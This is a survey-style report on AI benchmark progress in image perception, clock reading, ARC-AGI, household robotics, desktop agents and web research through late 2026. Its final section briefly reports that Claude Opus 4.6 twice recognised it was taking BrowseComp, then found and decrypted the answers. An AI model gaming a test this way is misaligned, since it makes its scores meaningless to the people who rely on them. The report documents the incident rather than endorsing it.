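A model answering a question about a picture first has to read the facts from the image, and good reasoning rarely makes up for a misread chart or clock. Image benchmarks differ in how much they test this step and how much they test knowledge and reasoning. In 2025 models were weakest on the tests that depend mostly on accurate seeing, but scores on several of those tests rose steeply in 2026.

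### How a language model takes in an image

Most language models that accept images use a vision encoder, a separate neural network that turns a picture into tokens. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, often 14 pixels on a side. The encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the others, so the numbers for one end of a line can reflect where the other end is. A connecting layer converts the adjusted lists into the format the language model uses for words.

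A 448 × 448 pixel image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Many models merge each block of four patches into one, which leaves 256 tokens. Each token then represents a square of 28 × 28 pixels, or 2,352 colour values.

A model can lose visual detail before it starts reasoning. If resizing shrinks a photo to a quarter of its width, a letter 20 pixels tall becomes 5 pixels tall. The encoder may also discard detail that it wasn't trained to keep. CLIP, an influential type of encoder, was trained to match pictures with their captions, and captions of clocks, such as "a clock on a station wall", seldom give the time.

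A clock's minute hand turns 6 degrees in one minute. If the hand is 40 pixels long after resizing, its tip moves about 4 pixels, much less than the width of a patch. The hour hand turns only half a degree. To read the time to the minute, a model needs an encoder that preserves these small shifts.

The encoder is usually a tiny part of the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 401 million parameters for the encoder and 2.8 trillion for the full model, about 7,000 times as many. This doesn't prove that the encoder is too small, since recognising shapes may take far fewer parameters than storing facts.

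### Tests of knowledge and tests of seeing

MMMU, released in 2023, has 11,500 university-level questions with images, in subjects from art history to engineering. GPT-4 answered about 34% of them correctly without seeing the images, roughly ten points above random guessing. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options instead of four, but still requires a lot of subject knowledge.

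Other benchmarks depend less on knowledge and more on careful looking. CharXiv's reasoning questions are about charts from research papers. ZeroBench has 100 visual puzzles that its designers made too hard for any leading model at the time. BabyVision tests skills that children acquire early, such as following a line through a tangle, and ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks.

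Moonshot AI's July 2026 comparison of frontier models supplies the later scores in this table for MMMU-Pro, CharXiv, ZeroBench and BabyVision:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 56% (GPT-4V, 2023) | 84% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76–89% |
| MMMU-Pro | 52% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 83.0%, or 86.5% with Python | 73–85% (estimated) |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 47% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88.9%, or 93.5% with Python | 80.5% |
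| ZeroBench | 0% (early 2025) | 23%, or 46% with Python | – |
| BabyVision | 50% (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) | 90.5% with Python | 94% |
| ClockBench | 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025) | 50% (early 2026) | 90% |

The two ZeroBench scores are not comparable because models had one attempt per question for the first and up to five for the second. BabyVision's early score comes from a model without access to Python.

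Stanford HAI lists MMMU among the tests on which models have reached or approached the human baseline. Progress on MMMU-Pro has since been slow. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* gives 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), and by July 2026 the best score without tools was only two points higher. Over about the same period, the best CharXiv score without tools rose from GPT-5.2's 82.1% to 88.9%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. CharXiv scores rose faster than MMMU-Pro scores, although MMMU-Pro scores may have been closer to the maximum that the test's answer key allows.

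### Reading a clock

ClockBench became a favourite example of jaggedness in 2025 because people find reading a clock easy. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, people scored 89.1% on the benchmark's 180 clocks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% and GPT-5 8.4%. Thirty-seven of the clocks show impossible times, which a model has to recognise as invalid. For the others, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* also lists follow-up questions, such as what time a clock would show if someone turned one hand by a given angle.

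Oddly, two reasoning models scored well below their ordinary counterparts on a later leaderboard on the same site. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version, while GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Training a model to reason in text evidently did not improve its clock reading and may have made it worse.

Stanford HAI then reported a top score of 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. The gap had roughly halved in about half a year. That score predates GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026.

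There is some indirect evidence that models have improved at reading clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November study of AI-generated pictures of clocks, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock-reading program to read the times in the pictures. The researchers are unlikely to have used either model if it still failed on most clocks. But the pictures showed fairly ordinary designs, such as "a minimalist white clock", and the choice of models is weaker evidence than a new ClockBench score would be.

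### Separating seeing from reasoning

A wrong answer about an image can come from misperception or from poor reasoning about something the model perceived correctly. Researchers can separate the two by choosing a task that needs almost no reasoning, such as reading an optician's chart. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked models which way the symbols on such charts pointed. Each chart required 61 judgements, and every model received the same charts and instructions in a fast mode and a thinking mode:

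| Model | Fast | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Thinking helped Grok a lot, Gemini a fair amount and Claude hardly at all, and GPT did slightly worse with it. When the researchers used Claude through Anthropic's API instead of the consumer app, it read 98.6% of the symbols correctly with the full prompt but only 50.1% with a reduced one. Changing a prompt can't restore detail that the encoder has discarded, so at least on these charts, Claude's encoder kept the directions of nearly all the symbols, and the language model failed to use them when the instructions were brief.

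Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, varied the amount of reasoning on other visual tasks in *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026). Raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its visual reasoning score from 42.4% to 74.2%, but its score for reading text in images rose only from 58.6% to 61.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than three points on either task. Longer reasoning apparently improves a model's reasoning about an image much more than its perception of the image, although Grok's result on the eye charts is an exception.

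Comparing scores with and without Python is another way to test whether models miss detail, because a model can use Python to crop an image, enlarge part of it or measure distances in pixels. Moonshot AI published such scores for five frontier models. Depending on the model, Python multiplied the odds of success by 1.1 to 1.5 on MMMU-Pro, 1.5 to 2.2 on CharXiv and 2.3 to 2.9 on ZeroBench. Of these three benchmarks, the gains were largest where fine detail matters most, as we would expect if models often miss detail when they can't use Python to inspect the image. However, Moonshot AI does not describe what the code did. Python also multiplied the odds by about 2 to 5 on MathVision, a set of illustrated mathematics problems, so part of its benefit may come from calculation.

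Mistakes in reading an image matter more when a task has many steps. In *AgentVista* (2026), agents had to combine images with web searches and other tools. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on 27.3% of tasks. Many failures began when a model misidentified something in an image and then searched for the wrong thing.

### Video

A model usually receives a video as a series of still frames. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, half an hour of video takes about 460,000 tokens, nearly half of what Kimi K3 can accept at once. Developers therefore often sample fewer frames or shrink them, and the model can miss a brief event that happens between two frames.

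Video-MME, from 2024, has 2,700 four-option questions about 900 videos that last up to an hour. The best early model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 75% from the video frames alone and 81% with subtitles. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.5%, both with subtitles. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled in two years. That gain is modest compared with those in coding and mathematics, although odds on different tests are only loosely comparable.

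A high score on Video-MME shows that a model can use footage and speech to find and interpret a relevant moment in a video, but not that it can follow an object continuously or time an event exactly. METR found that a video's length is a poor predictor of a question's difficulty, which also suggests that many questions depend on a short stretch of footage. MMVU, on which Kimi K3 scored 82.1%, has questions about specialist subjects such as chemistry and engineering, so it tests knowledge as well as visual understanding.

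### Gaps that closed in 2026

CharXiv's human baseline was among the first that models passed. GPT-5.2 had narrowly exceeded it by the end of 2025, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 8 points above it without tools.

Scores on BabyVision rose faster. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that the best model counted stacks of 3D blocks correctly only 20.5% of the time, while people scored 100%. On tracing lines through intersections, Gemini scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. Six months later, three of the five models in Moonshot AI's comparison scored above 85% on the whole benchmark when using Python. Models can now solve most of the tasks with a tool, but they may not see the line as a child does, since a program can trace it pixel by pixel.

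Models also improved at counting everyday objects. On Roboflow's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, scored 52.7% at counting (*Gemini 2.5 Pro vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*, 2026), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 71.6%. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 87.2% on visual reasoning, 15 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at low effort.

The largest jump was in reading sheet music, where a note's meaning can depend on a few pixels of vertical position. OpenAI had models transcribe string quartets and scored them by how few corrections a transcription would need, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Astra also improved sharply at clicking on the right part of a screen.

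Specialist charts are still harder for models than those in CharXiv. Chartography, part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, uses charts that professionals work from, such as survival curves in medicine and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon led with 71.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0%, up from 45.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the odds of success tripled between two OpenAI models released about two months apart.

Even simple perception was unreliable in mid-2026. None of the five models in Moonshot AI's comparison reached 60% on PerceptionBench, the company's own test of basic visual skills, although four of them scored above 81% on MMMU-Pro. In an informal test that Epoch AI described in May, models had to match each part of an IKEA product to the manual step that first used it, and the best scored around 40%. Models are also far from saturating ZeroBench.

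### Explanations for the lag

Lossy encoders are the most obvious explanation, and they surely cause some failures, since a model cannot read a letter that resizing has erased. But experiments suggest that encoders often keep more information than the language model uses. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on very simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross, and the models averaged 58%. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the output of vision encoders from open models, and these classifiers could recover the information needed to solve the tasks. Claude's 48-point swing on the eye charts suggests the same about a much newer model.

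The difficulty may lie in translating between the two networks. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested whether analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" hold in the vectors that text and vision models produce. For vision models, the researchers averaged the vectors for all pictures of a concept. The right answer was among the top ten candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every vision model. Vision encoders evidently arrange concepts differently from text models, which could make it harder for the connecting layer to translate between them. The result concerns whole concepts, though, and has little bearing on whether an encoder preserves details such as the angle of a clock hand.

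A shortage of exact labels would explain why clocks were so hard. The web is full of pictures of clocks, but few are labeled with the time, and nearly all watch advertisements show about ten past ten. A program can easily draw millions of clocks, charts or pages of music and record the right answer for each. If developers began to do this on a large scale, scores on such tests would rise sharply within one generation of models, as OpenAI's did on sheet music. OpenAI has not said whether it trained on such material. It credits Astra's progress in general to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the sheet-music gain could have come from either or both.

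Another plausible explanation is that models get less reinforcement learning on images, but developers don't publish how much of this training uses them. Qwen3-VL's two ClockBench scores show at least that training a model to reason does not automatically improve its visual perception. A program can instantly check a clock reading or a sum, so developers could reward correct answers to either just as easily. But clock reading trailed contest mathematics by years, so easy automatic checking was not enough to make a skill improve early.

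## Common sense, spatial reasoning and the physical world

A model that reads an image correctly may still misjudge what would happen if someone poured, pushed or walked around the things in it. Tests of this understanding range from text puzzles about everyday situations to chores for real robots. By late 2026, models matched or beat typical people on the best-known text and grid puzzles, while the few public results for household robots were still low.

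### Everyday situations in text

SimpleBench has 213 six-option questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. One sample question asks how many whole ice cubes are in a frying pan after someone has spent three minutes adding them while frying an egg. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, but models that fail tend to calculate an answer from the numbers in the question.

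SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* records 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about ninefold in two years. The best model's lead over people is less certain because, according to Epoch AI, the baseline comes from only nine participants, who answered only some of the questions.

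A Mastodon user's question about a car wash became well known in February 2026. The user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the same question ten times. Five models answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. In most wrong answers, the models recommended walking as quicker and better for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

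The results did not follow the models' general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right ten times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 was always wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias, in which models focus on the stated distance and overlook the unstated need to bring the car. The wording around the question also greatly affects accuracy. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to work through the situation and the task before answering. The model was right in all 100 trials when it received only those instructions. When they were part of two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

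Sonnet 4.6 evidently had the knowledge it needed but often failed to use it. A single question can expose that kind of failure, but it can't measure a rate of progress, especially once the question is so widely known that developers can train on it.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The tasks require no specialist knowledge. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, so the tasks test reasoning about spatial patterns more than visual perception.

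Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

Model scores fell back to the bottom of the scale with ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average person scored 60%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to IntuitionLabs.

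The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also holds a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which used an openly available language model. Several agents wrote and tested programs that carried out the suspected rule, and another agent revised their answers. The entry scored 87% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors, so high scores no longer require the largest commercial models.

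ARC-AGI-2's official human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. No single person had to solve them all, whereas the 98% on the first version was one person's result. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the comparable figure for the second version is about 53%. Models had passed the human average by February 2026, whether that average is 53% or 60%.

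### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with 135 small games in March 2026. At each step, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, notice what each action changes, guess what counts as winning and plan a route to it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on finishing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for one completed level as

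level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1.15. The human figure is the median among first-time players who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median player scores only 25%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that plays the first four levels perfectly and fails the last gets at most 10/15, or 67%. Thinking and note-taking are free, since they don't change the game.

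Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

OpenAI then looked into why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that made learning difficult. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history to make room. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about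 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize adopted a similar arrangement, the provider adapter, as a second official condition. It reports the scores of GPT-6 Astra under both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are scores on the semi-private set, games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
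| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write down for later. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on those notes to learn a game, and 99.9% with the adapter, which also let it keep its earlier reasoning, as it would in OpenAI's own products. The adapter is closer to the human test because people remember why they made a move, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

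Most news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still an eightfold increase. Earlier models already had some of this ability, though. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game and used it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games in July. The method reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the total.

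People score further below 100% on ARC-AGI-3 than the scale suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, and players finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%, so Sol with the two settings was already fairly close to an ordinary player. Astra at maximum effort did much better than that. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

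Scores have risen further since. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. However, the games are still very different from a physical setting such as a kitchen. The same action always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal, and the player has unlimited time to think between moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says it is unknown how robust Astra's models of unfamiliar worlds are, and suspects that Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks.

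### Distances, routes and falling balls

VSI-Bench, from December 2024, uses real rooms instead of grids. A model watches a video that someone filmed while walking through a home or office, then answers questions about the layout. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for measurements, which earn partial credit for being close. For example, an answer of 3 metres gets half marks if the true distance is 4 metres.

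Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the original study, scored about 45%, while people averaged 79%. Wizwand's *Human Level* lists later results from March 2026. This table compares people with one of the strongest models there:

| Skill | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | 95.8% | 43.0% |
| Order in which objects appear | 100% | 67.9% |
| Which object is closer | 94.7% | 64.8% |
| Counting objects | 94.3% | 69.6% |
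| Relative direction | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Size of an object | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| Distance in metres | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Size of the room | 45.9% | 67.1% |
| Average | 79.2% | 65.1% |

The average doesn't show that the model is better than people at all three kinds of measurement but much worse at planning a route. It may measure well because objects and rooms come in standard sizes that it can learn from text and pictures. Planning a route requires keeping a consistent map of the room and imagining each turn. These results predate the autumn 2026 models, so they are weak evidence that route planning is still a problem.

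The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) uses 100 simple drawings, each showing a ball above some ramps and three buckets. The model has to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. People get essentially all of them right, and random guessing scores 33%. Many models scored close to that in early 2025, but GPT-5 reached about 66% that August and Gemini 3 Pro around 90% in November. In a typical failure, a model describes a ramp as sloping the wrong way and then reasons correctly from that description, so some of the improvement may be in visual perception rather than physical reasoning.

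### Households and robots

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford, simulates a thousand household activities, chosen partly by asking people what they would want a robot to do. A program checks the end state, for instance whether every cup is in the cabinet. In the benchmark's 2025 contest, entrants had to get a two-armed robot on wheels to do 50 full-length chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations in which people operated the simulated robot by remote control.

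The winning system scored 26% with partial credit and fully completed only about 12% of its attempts. Errors add up over a long chore. A robot that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole chore only 36% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. A system trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of how to recover from a mistake, such as picking up a dropped cup. No comparable human success rate exists, because the demonstrations show only that people can do the chores by remote control.

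Scores on AA-Robotics v0.1 are much higher, but it tests something different. Artificial Analysis presents it as an early test of whether language models can understand physical situations, plan what to do and carry it out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. The company says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic tasks and that it is adding harder ones. It gives no human baseline with these scores. The benchmark covers general language models, not the specialised networks that much of household robotics uses to turn camera images into motor commands. A score of 79 therefore doesn't mean that Astra could do 79% of the chores in a home, and a first version can't show how fast scores are rising.

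Few trials use physical robots. In October 2025, the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, in which a language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner and has to deliver butter to someone in an office. The model must find the right package, navigate, notice if the person has moved, and wait until they have taken the butter. People controlling the same robot succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so poor hardware can't explain the gap. Models mostly had trouble with multi-step navigation and with keeping track of what the person was doing.

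Robots do much better at a task they have practised. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a system that made espresso drinks for 13 hours, after training that included reinforcement learning on its own attempts. By contrast, METR's two-minute horizon for coffee-making was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model without that practice. Neither figure measures how well a robot using a model released in late 2026 would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

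### Moravec's paradox and simpler explanations

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and balance, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they take enormous computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may need much less computation.

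The paradox describes 2026 well. That year, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best published scores on household tasks remained low. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes perceiving and acting in natural, cluttered scenes as fragile in otherwise capable systems. But part of the pattern comes from how people choose tests. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and skills that are easy for both rarely get a benchmark. The gap between people and AI on such benchmarks is therefore not evidence for the paradox.

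A skill's evolutionary age is also a poor guide to what improved next. Scores on SimpleBench and VPCT rose quickly, although on Moravec's account everyday common sense and intuitive physics should have stayed hard. Walking is a far older skill than folding laundry, but four-legged robots learned to cross rough ground well before any robot could tidy an ordinary house. Developers can easily simulate walking and automatically reward a robot for staying upright and moving forward, whereas cloth and clutter are much harder to simulate.

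That suggests a shortage of data. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens that Meta trained Llama 3 on. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total about 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Physical Intelligence used around 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year, for its first general model in 2024. Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they don't record the forces or motor commands that a robot needs to learn.

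Slow trials make the shortage worse and progress harder to measure. Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% takes roughly 400 attempts with each. If each attempt takes seven minutes, including cleanup, testing one system on one robot takes about 45 hours, while a coding benchmark of the same size can run in parallel overnight. This helps explain why few leading models have a public robot score.

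Scarce data and slow trials explain more than evolutionary age does, but they don't explain everything. Trials are much faster in simulation, yet the best BEHAVIOR system still failed most chores. Driving is a stronger counterexample. Tesla has recorded billions of miles, but METR's horizon for its system doubled only every 20 months. In both cases the system has to act continuously, can't undo mistakes, and meets many rare situations. ARC-AGI-3 has none of these difficulties, which may be why scores rose so quickly once models could retain their own reasoning.

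On this evidence, progress on everyday text puzzles, abstract grids and simple visual physics was slow only until 2025 or early 2026. Spatial reasoning from video was still uneven in March, and route planning was the clearest weakness. Household robotics seems most likely to be behind in late 2026, but its level of performance is much better documented than its rate of progress. The BEHAVIOR and Butter-Bench scores are about a year old and may be out of date, since SimpleBench and ARC-AGI-2 scores changed a lot within a year.

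## Web browsing, computer use and other multi-step tasks

Like a household robot, an AI agent working on a computer can ruin a long task with one early mistake. But researchers can copy a virtual computer, run hundreds of copies at once and reset each in seconds, which makes testing and training much easier than with robots. On the best-known test of short desktop tasks, scores rose from 12% to above the human baseline in about two years. On a newer test with tasks of an hour or more, the best agents leave most tasks incomplete.

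### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step, a program called the harness gives the model the current screen or web page, the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model may get a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text list of the items on the screen, with their positions) or both. It might reply with "click(300, 540)", which clicks 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

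A script then checks the state of the computer after the agent has finished. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deleting Amazon's cookies from a browser. One function fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine, and another checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. The script doesn't check how the agent deleted them, so the agent can use either the browser's menus or a command. Terminal-Bench, covered under coding, uses the same loop with text alone.

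### WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of them at launch, and people completed 78%. Xie and colleagues later gave 100 of the tasks to computer science students, who completed 88%, taking a median of 35 seconds per task. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent reached 58% in January 2025.

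OSWorld followed in April 2024 with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as spreadsheets, email and image editors. Students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model completed 12.24%, and even that score overstates its ability. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible and a model gets credit for recognising them, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8%.

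| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The March score comes from FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*. The August score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which also lists a complete agent system at 90.2%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers now report above-human scores, although an earlier study found that agents took longer than people.

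From the first row to the last, the odds of completing a task rose about 44-fold, or roughly fivefold a year. That is close to Kaliaperumal's estimate of 5.8-fold a year for SWE-bench Verified, as far as the two tests can be compared. But some of the rise comes from changes to the test. OSWorld's developers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, between the third and fourth rows, and the step limit rose from 15 in the first experiments to 100 for Fable 5.

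### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, introduced a much harder version of the benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes one in which the agent files an expense claim and has to read the policy, match receipts to bank charges, find personal details in an old report and react to an email that arrives while it is working.

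The benchmark has two scores. Epoch AI charts the stricter one, the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, out of about 27 per task. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* listed these results in early December:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
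| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.8 led at launch. The leaderboard now has two different entries for Opus 5, both at maximum reasoning effort, with no explanation of the difference. The odds of completing a task have risen 1.8-fold since launch if one entry is right, or threefold if the other is. Neither entry's percentage score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the runs may have covered different subsets.

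GPT-6 Astra is not on that leaderboard, but OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are partial scores, not completion rates, on a subset that works without internet access, and the times come from simulations. Leaderboard runs with partial scores between 69% and 73% completed only 33% to 39% of tasks, and Astra's completion rate may well be similar. The reduction in time is a clearer improvement than the higher score.

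These results also allow a rough update of METR's 2025 finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software. Computer use has improved very quickly since then but has not clearly caught up. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, so their computer-use horizons were probably well under 45 minutes. The older Opus 4.6 already had a software horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 5's higher score suggests a computer-use horizon approaching 1.6 hours, but METR's software horizon had reached about a work week by November, which is about 25 times as long.

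The time a task takes people is a weaker guide to its difficulty for models here than in software, though. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, the models earned less than 30% of the credit on 44% of tasks and more than 70% of the credit on only 11%. Some of these tasks depend on timing. A person can easily close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent clicks where the pop-up was in its last screenshot.

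### Research on the web

GAIA, a benchmark released in November 2023, has 466 questions that have short answers but usually take several steps to solve, such as finding a web page, opening a file and doing a calculation. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 67% on the public questions in February 2025.

OpenAI designed BrowseComp, released in April 2025, so that its answers would be much harder to find by searching. The question writers started from an obscure fact and wrote a hard question whose answer is easy to check. People working without AI gave up on 71% of the questions after about two hours and matched the answer key on about a quarter of all the questions.

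GPT-4o scored 0.6% on BrowseComp without web access and 1.9% with it. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without web access, so browsing helped little until models could work out what to look for. Deep research, which OpenAI had trained on this kind of question, scored 51.5%. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds of a correct answer had risen tenfold since deep research, but the small gap between the two latest models suggests that the benchmark is nearly saturated.

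An agent with web access may also find the test's answers online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them.

### Customer service with tools

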